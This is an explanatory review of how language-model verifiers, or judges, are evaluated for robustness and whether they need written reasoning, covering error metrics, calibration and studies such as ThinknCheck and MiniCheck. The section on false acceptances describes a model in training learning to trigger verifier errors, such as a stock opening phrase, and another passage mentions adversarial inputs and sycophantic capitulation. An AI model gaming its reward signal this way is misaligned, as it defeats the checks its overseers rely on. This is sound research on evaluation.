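# How language-model verifiers hold up when reasoning is removed, inputs are altered or the model is smaller

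## What language-model verifiers do and how their robustness is measured

A language-model verifier is a language model that takes in a claim, an answer or a worked solution and returns a verdict, which is a decision about whether it is correct or supported. Many papers call the verifier a "judge". Fact-checkers use verifiers to compare statements with sources, and benchmark builders use them to grade answers. Developers also use them to choose among candidate answers or to reward another model during training. People use verifiers mainly because models produce too much output for experts to check. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, note that experts needed substantial work to annotate a few thousand model outputs, and that a deployed system can produce as many in seconds.

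Robustness concerns how a verifier's verdict changes when the reasoning is removed, the claim is reworded, the source is withheld or the model is replaced with a smaller one. It is hard to measure because an unchanged verdict may come from a sound verifier or from one that makes little use of its input.

### Three kinds of checking

In an example from *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the verifier receives the claim "Queen is a British rock band formed in London" and numbered sentences from a document, one of which settles the claim. It answers "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". These are the labels of FEVER, which *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) describes as one of the most widely studied fact-checking benchmarks.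 The label "not enough information" is the easiest to misuse. The instructions to the verifier in *LLMpedia* (2026) explain it with a founding date. If the claim gives 1850 and the evidence gives 1920, the evidence refutes the claim, but if the evidence doesn't give a date, the claim remains undecided. A claim can therefore be true and still lack sufficient evidence in the text provided, as *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) stresses. The correct verdict depends on both the claim and the evidence. Researchers call the verdict's dependence on that evidence "grounding", as opposed to parametric knowledge, which is what the model learned in training.

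A verifier that checks a final answer usually has no document to check it against, so it must rely on what it learned in training or, for a mathematical question, work out the answer. In an example from *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026), a model is asked when Toyota first came to the United States and answers 1958. The reference answer is 1957, so the verifier, which does not see the reference, should return "incorrect".

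A verifier can also check the steps that come with an answer, called the solution trace. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) formally defines this task as taking a problem and a trace and returning either the position of the first faulty step or a symbol meaning that every step is sound. Suppose a problem asks how many apples there are in two bags of two apples each, and the solution adds the number of bags to the number of apples per bag, 2 + 2 = 4. A check of the final answer should pass this solution, but a check of the steps should reject it. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar case, in which entirely flawed logic leads to the right answer, to explain why some verifiers score each step. Ke, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning*, call these two kinds of checking outcome-level and process-level.

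### What an experimenter can take away

An ablation removes one part of a system to see what depended on it. For verifiers, "without reasoning" is ambiguous because "reasoning" can refer to two different texts.

One way to test a verifier is to remove its own reasoning, the text it writes before its verdict. Some models have a thinking mode that can be switched off, so that they give only the verdict. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) and *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) both ran small Qwen3 models as judges with thinking on and off, and compared each judge's accuracy in the two modes.

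The other kind of reasoning that can be removed is the solution trace, written by whoever produced the answer. Tu and colleagues varied only whether the judge saw this trace along with the question and answer. Their judges gave direct verdicts in both conditions, so the experiment isolates the effect of the trace and does not test whether judges would do better by writing out their own reasoning. The two kinds of reasoning can be removed separately or together. For example, a verifier may reason at length about an answer shown without its trace, or return a single word after reading a long trace.

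Some tests involve smaller deletions. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, deleted only one required step from worked solutions to grade-school word problems. In claim-checking, Deng and colleagues deleted the evidence sentences that the verifier itself had cited.

Experimenters also change inputs without removing anything. A perturbation is any controlled change to the input, such as a paraphrase, a few typos or an altered number. It may or may not change the correct verdict.

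### When a verdict should move

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, state two requirements. If a change leaves the truth of the matter untouched, the verdict should stay the same. If a change removes or reverses the grounds for the verdict, the verdict should change. Write $v(x)$ for the verdict on an item $x$ and $T$ for a change to that item. Then

$$S = \Pr[\,v(Tx) = v(x)\,] \quad \text{over changes that keep the correct verdict,}$$

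$$R = \Pr[\,v(Tx) \neq v(x)\,] \quad \text{over changes that alter it.}$$

A good verifier scores high on both $S$ and $R$. One that always returns "correct" has $S = 1$ and $R = 0$, and it would get a perfect score on a test made up only of harmless rewordings. A verifier that reverses its verdict after every edit has $S = 0$ and $R = 1$. The plain average is 0.5 in both cases, so Chen and colleagues insist on reporting both numbers.

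They then tested how well seven judges could tell whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, with human annotators deciding which edits mattered. At a comparable level of stability, the judges held steady through almost all of the harmless edits (average $S = 0.945$) but responded to fewer than a third of the edits that should have changed the verdict (average $R = 0.319$). Stability, which most robustness tests measure, is therefore little indication of whether a judge will respond to edits that matter. The edits were minimal by design and concerned a single kind of error, so 0.319 is not a general rate of response to such edits.

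*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) applies the same two-sided requirement to the written policy that a safety judge enforces, and notes that a judge that ignores the policy altogether could look perfectly robust to rewording. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) generates both tests that invert the correct label and tests that change only layout or phrasing.

It can be hard to tell which sort of change an edit has made. The size of the edit is no guide, since swapping one quantifier can make a claim false while rewriting a whole paragraph can leave it true. The correct verdict can also depend on what the verifier is asked. Madiraju's judges passed solutions with a deleted step 78 to 99% of the time, but this does not necessarily violate the second requirement. The judges were asked whether the answer followed, and a reader can often fill in a missing multiplication. Madiraju concedes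 that passing such a solution is defensible. The figure measures insensitivity to omissions. To show that judges accept invalid reasoning, an experiment would have to delete steps that nobody could infer, or ask explicitly whether the solution is complete.

The correct behaviour is clearer for the other removals. An answer of 1958 is still wrong if the verifier can't see the reasoning behind it, or if the verifier writes no reasoning before its verdict, though either change may make the verifier more or less accurate. Removing all the evidence for a claim changes the correct verdict to "not enough information", so a verifier that still answers "supported" is wrong even though its verdict is stable.

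### Error rates and the share of right answers

A verifier can go wrong by passing a wrong item or by failing a right one:

$$\text{FAR} = \frac{\text{wrong items passed}}{\text{all wrong items}}, \qquad \text{FRR} = \frac{\text{right items failed}}{\text{all right items}}.$$

FAR is the false-acceptance rate and FRR the false-rejection rate. Papers often call them the false-positive and false-negative rates, as do Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on right items and the accuracy on wrong items:

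$$\text{BA} = \frac{(1-\text{FRR}) + (1-\text{FAR})}{2}.$$

Ordinary accuracy weights the two groups by how common they are. If a share $p$ of the items is right,

$$\text{Accuracy} = p\,(1-\text{FRR}) + (1-p)\,(1-\text{FAR}).$$

When $p$ is close to 1, the second term almost vanishes, and with it nearly everything that a verifier is for.

Suppose 940 of 1,000 answers are right. A verifier that accepts everything has 94% accuracy. Its FRR is 0 and its FAR is 100%, so its balanced accuracy is (100 + 0) / 2 = 50%, the level expected from random guessing. A second verifier rejects 48 of the 60 wrong answers but also rejects 94 of the 940 right ones. Its accuracy is (846 + 48) / 1,000 = 89.4%, lower than the first verifier's, but its balanced accuracy is higher, at (90 + 80) / 2 = 85%.

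The figure of 94% comes from a real test. Tu and colleagues had the model Qwen3-8B answer 500 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and it got 94% of them right. They then used the same model as judge, with and without the solution trace. Their results give each kind of error as a share of all answers; turned into counts, they look like this:

| | Answer alone | Answer with trace |
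|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.2% | 94.6% |
| Wrong answers passed | 12 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Right answers failed | 112 of 470 | 1 of 470 |
| Balanced accuracy | 68.1% | 56.6% |

Showing the judge the trace raised its accuracy by 19 points but lowered its balanced accuracy by more than 11, because the judge then accepted nearly every answer. Tu and colleagues warn that the easy dataset creates an illusion of improvement. The balanced figures are imprecise because they rest on only 30 wrong answers, but a jump from 12 to 26 is unlikely to be chance.

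Some papers rescale balanced accuracy so that chance is zero. *VerifierBench* (2026) reports $2\,\text{BA} - 100$ in percentage points, so a constant verdict scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 100. Work on training calls the same quantity Youden's index and writes it as a fraction, $J = 1 - \text{FAR} - \text{FRR}$. The verifier with 85% balanced accuracy has $J = 0.70$.

Balanced accuracy does not depend on the proportion of right and wrong answers, so results from an easy and a hard dataset are on the same scale. The scores may still differ, since wrong answers to hard questions may also be harder to spot. Balanced accuracy also does not show whether a verifier errs more by accepting wrong answers or by rejecting right ones. A score of 75% can mean that it misjudges 25% of each, or that it accepts every right answer and half of the wrong ones. A paper that reports balanced accuracy should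 therefore also report FAR and FRR.

For somebody choosing among answers the number that matters is precision, the share of accepted answers that are right:

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{p\,(1-\text{FRR})}{p\,(1-\text{FRR}) + (1-p)\,\text{FAR}}.$$

Lu and colleagues study the simplest such scheme, in which one model keeps producing answers until the verifier accepts one. With unlimited attempts, the accuracy of the accepted answer approaches the verifier's precision, so the gain from having a verifier is its precision minus the solver's own accuracy. Precision depends heavily on $p$, even with the error rates of the verifier above held at 20% for FAR and 10% for FRR. If 94% of the candidate answers are right, precision is 98.6% and the gain is under 5 points. If only 20% are right, the gain is 33 points, but precision is 53%, so nearly half of the answers the verifier accepts are wrong.

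### Flip rates

When researchers perturb an input they often report the flip rate, the share of items on which the verdict changes. With $v_i$ for the verdict on the original item, $v_i'$ for the verdict on the altered one, and $N$ items,

$$\text{Flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\,v_i' \neq v_i\,].$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the verdict changed and 0 otherwise. The formula does not use the correct verdict, so the flip rate measures stability and not correctness, as Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) state in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*. They added typos and broken punctuation to passages and compared each judge's verdicts with its own verdicts on the clean text. The flip rate equals $1 - S$ and should be low for harmless changes, but it equals $R$ and should be high for changes that alter the truth, so it cannot be interpreted unless the kind of change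 is stated.

Even for harmless changes, the flip rate doesn't show whether verdicts became more or less accurate. If 10 verdicts in 100 flip, the rate is 10% whether they all go from wrong to right, raising accuracy by 10 points, or all go from right to wrong, lowering it by 10. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, raise this objection about models that change their answers when a user pushes back, where a single rate counts corrections and capitulations together.

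Many verifiers also give different verdicts on the same input from one run to the next. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13 to 0.24% of its verdicts across repeated runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5 to 10%. A flip rate of 6% after a paraphrase would therefore be a clear effect for Haiku but might be only run-to-run noise for Sonnet. For this reason, *JudgeSense* (2026), which tested 25 judges on reworded requests, recommends reporting stability against a baseline of repeated runs on the same input.

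### Confidence

A verifier can give a confidence along with its verdict, either as a number it writes out or as a probability the experimenter computes from its output. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches the share of verdicts that are correct. Let $c_i$ be the confidence in verdict $i$, and let $z_i$ be 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 otherwise. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sets out the three usual measures of calibration for models that answer questions, and the same formulas apply to verdicts.

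Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence and compares, within each bin, the average confidence with the share of correct verdicts:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\,\bigr|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of verdicts in bin $b$. Suppose a verifier gives 100 verdicts. On 60 of them it reports confidence 0.9, and 45 of those are correct, which is 75%. On the other 40 it reports 0.6, and 26 are correct, which is 65%. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, so

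$$\text{ECE} = 0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.11.$$

The verifier's scores are too high at the top of the range and slightly too low at the bottom. The formula uses absolute values, so these errors do not cancel.

The Brier score skips the bins and averages the squared error over single verdicts:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - z_i)^2.$$

Lower is better, and here it comes to 0.218.

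AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures whether confidence separates correct verdicts from wrong ones. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c_i > c_j \mid z_i = 1, z_j = 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c_i = c_j \mid z_i = 1, z_j = 0).$$

A value of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means complete separation. In the example, the value is about 0.56, so confidence is a poor guide to which verdicts to recheck.

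A verifier's confidence can be well calibrated but useless. In the example, 71 of the 100 verdicts are correct. If every confidence were replaced with 0.71, the ECE would drop to zero, as Wang and colleagues point out for any constant set to the overall accuracy. The Brier score would also improve, to 0.206. But AUROC would fall to 0.5, and nobody could use the confidences to decide which verdicts to send to a human. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for citation verifiers, counts confidence as useful only if it distinguishes correct verdicts from wrong ones.

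### What a false acceptance costs

In a single check, an error affects only the item being checked. A false acceptance lets through a wrong answer or an unsupported claim, and a false rejection throws out a good one. Which error is worse depends on the use. For example, a newspaper would probably rather recheck a true sentence than print a false one.

False acceptances do more harm when a verifier's scores are used to train a model. The model produces many answers, the verifier scores them, and training makes the rewarded kind more likely. If the verifier rejects a right answer, the model loses some signal, but other right answers to similar questions still earn a reward. If it accepts a wrong answer because of a feature that the model can reproduce, such as a stock opening phrase, training reinforces that feature and the error becomes more frequent. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the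 Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors in this setting and concluded that whether the model can learn to trigger an error matters more than how often the error occurs at the start. When errors are random, the difference in harm between false acceptances and false rejections is modest. In one code-generation experiment that they cite, with $J$ held at 0.3, training ended at a score of 14.6 when most errors were false acceptances and 16.0 when most were false rejections, compared with 20.8 with a clean reward. Errors that the model could learn to trigger sometimes made training collapse.

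## The view that a verifier must reason before its verdict

A language model produces its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. A verifier that gives a direct verdict must therefore reach it in a single pass over the input. Suppose the claim is that a company's profit doubled, and the document gives only revenue and costs for the two years. The model would have to do two subtractions and a comparison internally before writing its first word. If it writes its reasoning first, the result of each subtraction becomes part of the text, and the model can use both results to make the comparison.

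This is the main argument for making verifiers reason before they decide. If it is right, written reasoning should help most when a check takes several steps that depend on one another, and should make little difference when the check takes only one step.

### The generative verifiers of 2024

Before 2024 developers usually trained verifiers as classifiers, which read a solution and return a number without any text. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, had the model answer in words instead. In the simpler version, the verifier reads a problem $x$ and a solution $y$, and its score is the probability it gives to "Yes" in reply to the question whether the answer is correct. In the other version it first writes a rationale $v$, and the score depends on that text as well:

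$$r_{\text{direct}} = p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y), \qquad r_{\text{reasoned}} = p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v).$$

In one example, a man cancels cable television at 60 dollars a month. He takes Netflix for 10 dollars, plus two other services that normally cost 10 dollars each, with 20% off for taking both. The solution under review treats 10 dollars as the full price of the pair, so it discounts the pair to 8 dollars and gets a saving of 42 dollars instead of 34. A classifier gave this solution a score of 0.999. The verifier that wrote out its reasoning priced the pair at 16 dollars, found the mismatch, and gave the solution 0.0015. The gap was smaller on a harder algebra problem, where the classifier gave a wrong solution 0.827 and the reasoning verifier gave it 0.438, which is correctly below 0.5 but not by much.

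Choosing among candidate solutions with the reasoning verifier raised the share of GSM8K problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. Written reasoning doesn't account for the whole gain, since any competent verifier would have raised the figure. Zhang and colleagues also averaged each score over 32 separate rationales, so the result reflects both reasoning and repeated sampling.

### One model with thinking on and off

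Switching one model's thinking mode on and off gives a cleaner comparison. In September 2025 *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* did this with Qwen3 at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters (0.6B, 1.7B and 4B) on RewardBench, a benchmark in which each item has a prompt, a better response and a worse one. The judge picks the better response, so guessing scores 50%. The researchers showed every pair in both orders. They also gave the non-thinking judge various kinds of help, to see whether a cheaper aid could replace reasoning: worked examples, a rubric, a reference answer from Claude Sonnet 3.5, or a combination of several judgments. The results for the 4B model, in per cent correct, were:

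| Qwen3-4B | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 95.11 | 60.09 | 84.19 | 77.06 | 1.00 |
| No thinking, judgments combined | 96.09 | 61.73 | 84.46 | 77.77 | 3.00 |
| No thinking, seven examples | 94.27 | 69.41 | 91.69 | 79.15 | 8.16 |
| No thinking, rubric | 93.16 | 68.86 | 95.34 | 78.52 | 1.28 |
| No thinking, reference answer | 95.11 | 70.34 | 90.00 | 85.65 | 1.42 |
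| Thinking | 96.09 | 78.78 | 87.70 | 96.08 | 1.82 |

The last column averages the relative amount of computation over the four categories. The results fit the prediction well, since thinking adds 19 points in "Reasoning", which consists of mathematics and code, but only one in ordinary chat. The aids helped less than thinking in the two hardest categories, and the seven examples used more than four times as much computation. Thinking also spoiled few verdicts that were right without it. In "Reasoning", only the thinking judge was right on 16.58% of items, and only the non-thinking judge on 1.72%. In a smaller test in 23 languages, thinking raised average accuracy from 75.57% to 84.45%, with a gain in every language.

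Safety was the exception, with the rubric beating thinking by almost 8 points. The examples and the reference answer also beat thinking. At 1.7B, thinking raised safety accuracy by only 0.1 points, to 71.69%, while the rubric raised it to 84.46%. The researchers argue that judging safety means applying a policy, and the rubric spelled out what a proper refusal looks like, which a judge that doesn't know the criteria can't work out by thinking longer.

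The smallest model, at 0.6B parameters, is a different kind of exception. Thinking raised its accuracy by about 19 points in both "Chat" and "Reasoning", but it stayed below 50% on "Chat Hard" (46.60%) and "Safety" (48.11%). Some of that shortfall is due to formatting, since in thinking mode the model failed to give a verdict in the required form on 7.02% and 4.32% of these items, respectively. If the scoring treated those as errors, the usable verdicts were right almost exactly half the time, no better than guessing.

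In non-thinking mode, the judge probably wrote more than a bare verdict. By the study's estimates, generating output took 23% of the 4B judge's computation on "Reasoning" items in this mode, far more than a single letter needs. The 19-point gain therefore seems to measure the difference between long reasoning and a short written answer, and does not show how well a bare verdict would do.

Second, the extra computation for thinking looks low because the total includes reading the prompt, which takes the same amount in both modes. For output alone, thinking took about seven times as much computation as not thinking on "Reasoning" items. *Reasoning Is Not Free*, which measures computation in tokens, gives ratios between 3.4 and 11.2 for Qwen3-4B on three datasets.

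That later study, which used three benchmarks and Qwen3 models up to 8B, also found that reasoning helped most in mathematics and coding. On safety and knowledge questions it helped little and sometimes hurt. In some of the cases the researchers read, reasoning led judges to irrelevant considerations and then to the worse answer. The researchers also trained a small network to decide, item by item, whether the judge should think. On data like its training data, this matched, and often exceeded, the accuracy of always thinking, with about half the compute. Higher accuracy was possible only because thinking turns some right verdicts into wrong ones.

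### Irrelevant cues and deliberate manipulation

Reasoning might also protect a verdict from features unrelated to quality. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* tested this with the 4B model on 1,000 sampled items, measuring how often the judge's choice stayed the same after a change to the answers or prompt. In the test for verbosity bias, where another model padded the worse answer with redundant sentences, consistency was 73.86% without thinking and 83.48% with it. Thinking also raised consistency from 83.36% to 91.27% when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, and from 86.55% to 91.77% when they added a line stating that 90% of people preferred one answer. Accuracy rose as well, so the more consistent verdicts were also better. On "Chat Hard" items, however, thinking slightly lowered consistency, from 85.68% to 83.69%, when the prompt named the supposed author of an answer.

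In January 2025, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues reported a related result for o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models, in *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness*. They varied how much the models reasoned and measured how often an adversary who controlled part of the input could cause a wrong or forbidden answer. More reasoning lowered the adversary's success rate on many tasks, often to near zero, without any training against the attacks. It helped when the rules made the right response clear, but results were mixed when the policy was open to interpretation, much as they were in the "Safety" category of RewardBench. Most of the tasks involved solving problems or following rules, and few resembled checking someone else's answer, so the study supports this view of verifiers mainly by analogy.

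### Training a small verifier to reason

The largest reported effect of reasoning on a verifier comes from claim-checking. In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a compressed version of Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters. They took 30,400 claim-document pairs from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of nine fact-checking datasets, and had GPT-4o-mini write brief reasoning and a verdict for each. They kept the 24,100 pairs on which GPT-4o-mini's verdict matched the dataset's label, and trained Gemma to produce the reasoning followed by YES or NO. For the ablation, they trained a second copy on the same pairs with the same settings to produce only YES or NO.

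They tested both on a separate part of LLM-AggreFact, on the scientific claims of SciFact, and on GSMClaims, a set of arithmetic claims that they built from GSM8K. The scores are balanced accuracy, except for GSMClaims, where right and wrong claims are equally common and plain accuracy serves:

| Gemma 3 1B | LLM-AggreFact | SciFact | GSMClaims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, direct verdict | 55.7 | – | – |
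| Untrained, prompted to reason | 51.4 | – | – |
| Trained on verdicts only | 57.5 | 21.7 | 49.4 |
| Trained on reasoning and verdicts | 78.1 | 64.7 | 52.2 |

With trained reasoning, the 1B model scored 78.1 on LLM-AggreFact, slightly above the 77.4 scored by MiniCheck, a specialised verifier seven times its size that writes no reasoning. The comparison slightly favours the 1B model, which had trained on the same nine sources that make up the test. Its score is still strong for a model that can run on modest hardware.

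The arithmetic results fit the theory less well. If written steps help because they let a model compute in sequence, GSMClaims should show the largest gain, but it shows the smallest. The training examples mostly required matching a claim to a text, and the model had apparently not learned to do arithmetic in its reasoning, so writing out the steps helped little. A variant trained with about 1,000 additional scientific and arithmetic examples, some of them from GSMClaims, reached 61.0%.

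Rao and colleagues also sorted the verifier's outputs on LLM-AggreFact into ten equal groups by length of reasoning. Balanced accuracy was highest for medium-length reasoning and fell off in both directions. With very short reasoning, the model answered YES too readily, often because the claim shared words with the document. With very long reasoning, it rejected supported claims too often. Rao and colleagues warn that length is not the cause. Difficult claims that draw on more evidence also lead to longer reasoning, so the drop in accuracy with very long reasoning may only reflect harder items. Shortening the reasoning would not necessarily improve those verdicts.

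### Reasoning without training for it

Asking the untrained Gemma model to reason step by step lowered its score from 55.7 to 51.4, almost to chance. Rao and colleagues tried only one prompt, so another wording might have done better. But Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found in *Process Reward Models That Think* that even models already trained to reason at length do badly when first used as verifiers. They asked several open reasoning models, from 1.5B to 32B parameters, to check solutions to competition mathematics problems step by step.

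Many of the outputs contained no usable verdict. Some gave a verdict in the wrong format. In others, the model started solving the problem itself and never judged the given solution, which Khalifa and colleagues attribute to its training. In the rest, it tried one check after another until it ran out of tokens, or repeated itself endlessly. For one 14B model, accurate checks mostly took fewer than 3,000 tokens, while inaccurate ones clustered at 7,000 to 8,000, and many of those never reached a conclusion. Changing a few words of the instructions could move the F1 score, a combined measure of error detection, by 3 to 4 points.

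A little training fixed most of this. Khalifa and colleagues sampled checks from the 32B model and kept 1,000 that were reasonably short, followed the format and agreed with human labels on every step. Training on these raised every model's F1 score, by more than 70 points for the smallest, the 1.5B model. That model must have scored below 30 before training, so much of its gain must have come from learning to finish a check and state a verdict.

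Requiring checks to agree only on the final verdict, rather than on every step, produced almost twice as many training examples but a clearly worse verifier. A check can reach the right verdict by luck, and training on it then teaches the model faulty reasoning.

The trained verifiers also provide some of the best evidence that reasoning helps with hard cases. Khalifa and colleagues compared them with classifiers built from the same models and trained on about 712,000 step labels, roughly ninety times as many as the reasoning verifiers had. In choosing among candidate solutions, the reasoning verifiers did as well or better overall, and their advantage was mainly on the harder problems. One weakness was that after marking one step as wrong, a reasoning verifier became more likely to mark later steps as wrong too.

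### What the 20.6-point gap can show

The other results for the verdict-only model make it hard to accept the difference between 78.1 and 57.5 in *ThinknCheck* as a direct measure of how much reasoning helps a small verifier.

The oddest score is its 21.7 on SciFact. Chance is 50%, so a model giving valid answers would have to be systematically wrong to score 21.7. Reversing its verdicts would then give 78.3, far above the score of the version with reasoning. The model is unlikely to have learned to tell supported from unsupported scientific claims that well and then answered backwards, but mixed-up labels in the scoring could produce the same figure.

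Unusable outputs are another candidate. Suppose a share $u$ of the outputs in each class contains no readable verdict and counts as wrong, and the remaining verdicts are right with probability $a$. Then

$$\text{BA} = (1-u)\,a.$$

With $a = 0.5$, a score of 21.7 requires $u = 0.57$, so more than half the outputs would have been unusable. Rao and colleagues don't report the rate of invalid outputs, so the cause is unknown. Either way, the 43-point gap on SciFact is poor evidence for their conclusion that reasoning "drives generalization".

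On LLM-AggreFact, the verdict-only model scores above chance, but training on some 24,000 examples raised its score by only 1.8 points over the untrained model, a suspiciously small gain. AlignScore, a verifier about a third of its size that also writes no reasoning, scored 70.4 on the same test. A small model can evidently learn the task without writing out its reasoning, so something in this particular training recipe must have held the verdict-only model back.

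Imbalance in the training data may partly explain the result. Rao and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, and if the class weights they used for it follow the usual inverse-frequency rule, about 79% of the correct answers were YES. A model that learned to always say YES would get most such examples right and still score at chance. The copy with reasoning had the same imbalance, but it also had to learn the reasoning text, which differs from claim to claim.

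Sampling probably affected the results too. Rao and colleagues sampled outputs at a temperature of 1.0, so a model that puts 70% of its probability on the right answer will still give the wrong one 30% of the time, whereas taking the more probable answer would make it right every time. Sampling causes far fewer of these errors after written reasoning, because the reasoning usually leaves one verdict with nearly all the probability. Khalifa and colleagues observed that scores from reasoning verifiers cluster near 0 and 1. Some of the 20.6 points may therefore come from errors that sampling introduced when models gave direct verdicts with less certainty.

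Even if all of this were fixed, the ablation would still remove the reasoning from training as well as from the output. The verdict-only copy learned from one word per example, while the other copy learned from a whole passage in which a much stronger model showed which sentences bear on the claim and why. The gap between the two copies therefore doesn't show whether the verifier needs to write out its reasoning before each verdict or only needed more informative training.

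Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SCI-Verifier*, trained verifiers to decide whether a scientific answer is equivalent to a reference answer, which may require factorising an expression or changing its form. Leaving the reasoning out of training caused a "substantial performance drop". But the reasoning examples came from larger models, so this ablation too does not separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of learning from a larger model. Training on full-length reasoning worked no better than training on short summaries, so a few well-chosen steps appear to be enough for this task.

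*CoVerRL* (2026) trained a 1.7B Qwen3 model jointly to solve problems and verify solutions, without labelled answers. With thinking off, the verifier's output shrank within 100 training steps to stock sentences such as "The answer is correct", and the verifier was less accurate throughout training than with thinking on. The verifier's quality affects what the model learns next here, so turning thinking off changed the course of training as well as the final check.

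With this data and sampling method, this 1B model did 20.6 points better with reasoning than without. A fairer test of whether the verifier needs to write out its reasoning would use the verifier trained on reasoning but skip straight to the verdict, taking whichever of YES and NO the model gives the higher probability. If its score stayed near 78, the benefit would come from the training, and the verifier could skip the reasoning in use. If the score fell towards 57, the benefit would depend on writing out the reasoning before the verdict.

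## The view that a verifier can judge without written reasoning

The copy of Gemma that Rao and colleagues trained on verdicts alone scored 57.5 on LLM-AggreFact, but other verifiers that write no reasoning do much better. One of them, from *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024), scored 74.7 with 770 million parameters, fewer than Gemma has.

The argument for direct verdicts is that such differences come from the training examples. If the examples force a model to compare every part of a claim with the document, it can learn to do so in a single pass. The probability it assigns to its verdict then carries more information than the verdict alone. On this view, written reasoning is optional extra computation that sometimes makes the result worse.

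### Training for direct verdicts

AlignScore, from 2023, relied on a great deal of data. As Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024) describe in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, its developers took 4.7 million examples from datasets made for seven tasks, including question answering, paraphrase and summarisation. They turned each example into a context, a claim and a label, and trained RoBERTa, a language model with 355 million parameters, to predict the label. To check a long text, AlignScore splits the document into chunks $d_j$ of about 350 tokens and the claim into sentences $s_1, \dots, s_m$. It scores every sentence against every chunk, keeps the best chunk for each sentence, and averages:

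$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_j \; p(\text{aligned} \mid d_j, s_i).$$

A sentence that needs facts from two distant chunks can therefore score low even though the document supports it.

Wang, Kulkarni and Qi also found that small edits could mislead AlignScore. Its score for a correct claim about the height of some mountains fell from 0.98 to 0.02 when they wrote "2000" instead of "2,000". They fixed this by removing noisy training examples, keeping about a tenth of the original number, and adding examples with altered names and numbers. The new verifier, which had a different base model, gave the reformatted claim 0.86. With AlignScore's own base model, the smaller and cleaner dataset raised the average score on their benchmarks from 83.2 to 84.1.

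Tang and colleagues built examples in which one missing sentence changes the verdict. GPT-3.5 split a human-written claim into separate facts. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support it only in combination. For example, if the fact is that a museum is older than a library, one sentence might date the museum to 1890 and the other might date the library to 1920. GPT-4 then wrote a document containing all the sentences, which supports the claim, and others that each omitted one sentence. If a check confirmed that the remaining facts did not supply the missing information, Tang and colleagues paired the claim with the shorter document as an example of an unsupported claim.

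A second method started from human-written documents. GPT-4 summarised a passage, and the researchers deleted the passage's sentences one at a time to see which deletions left the summary unsupported. Both methods pair the same claim with a document that supports it and a nearly identical one that doesn't, so counting shared words works poorly. Together they produced 14,000 examples. For two of their three models, Tang and colleagues added 21,000 from ANLI, a collection of difficult questions about whether one text implies another. The trained verifier outputs a number between 0 and 1 and passes the claim if the number is above 0.5.

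| Verifier | Parameters | Training examples | LLM-AggreFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 355M | 4.7 million | 70.4 |
| AlignScore, trained further as a MiniCheck | 355M | 14,000 more | 72.7 |
| MiniCheck on DeBERTa | 355M | 35,000 | 72.6 |
| Flan-T5, trained on ANLI only | 770M | 163,000 | 61.4 |
| MiniCheck on Flan-T5 | 770M | 35,000 | 74.7 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 7B | 35,000 | 77.4 |

The two Flan-T5 models are the strongest evidence for this view. They share a base model and neither writes any reasoning, but the one trained on better examples scored 13.3 points higher with less than a quarter as many examples. GPT-4 scored 75.3 on the same test, at more than 400 times the cost.

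Tang and colleagues also tried splitting each claim into its facts and checking each fact separately, which gives the verifier some of the structure that written reasoning would provide. GPT-4 gained 0.3 points and the Flan-T5 verifier lost 1.4, while the method cost two to four times as much.

Bespoke Labs, the company that developed the 7B model, reports the score of 77.4 in its *Bespoke MiniCheck* documentation. The model card, *Llama-3.1-Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B*, includes an example based on a sentence about students who meet in a library to study for their final exams. The model gives 0.984 to the claim that they are preparing for an examination and 0.011 to the claim that they are on vacation. The company credits careful data selection for much of the improvement over the smaller models, but it changed the data and the model size together, so the scores don't show how much each contributed.

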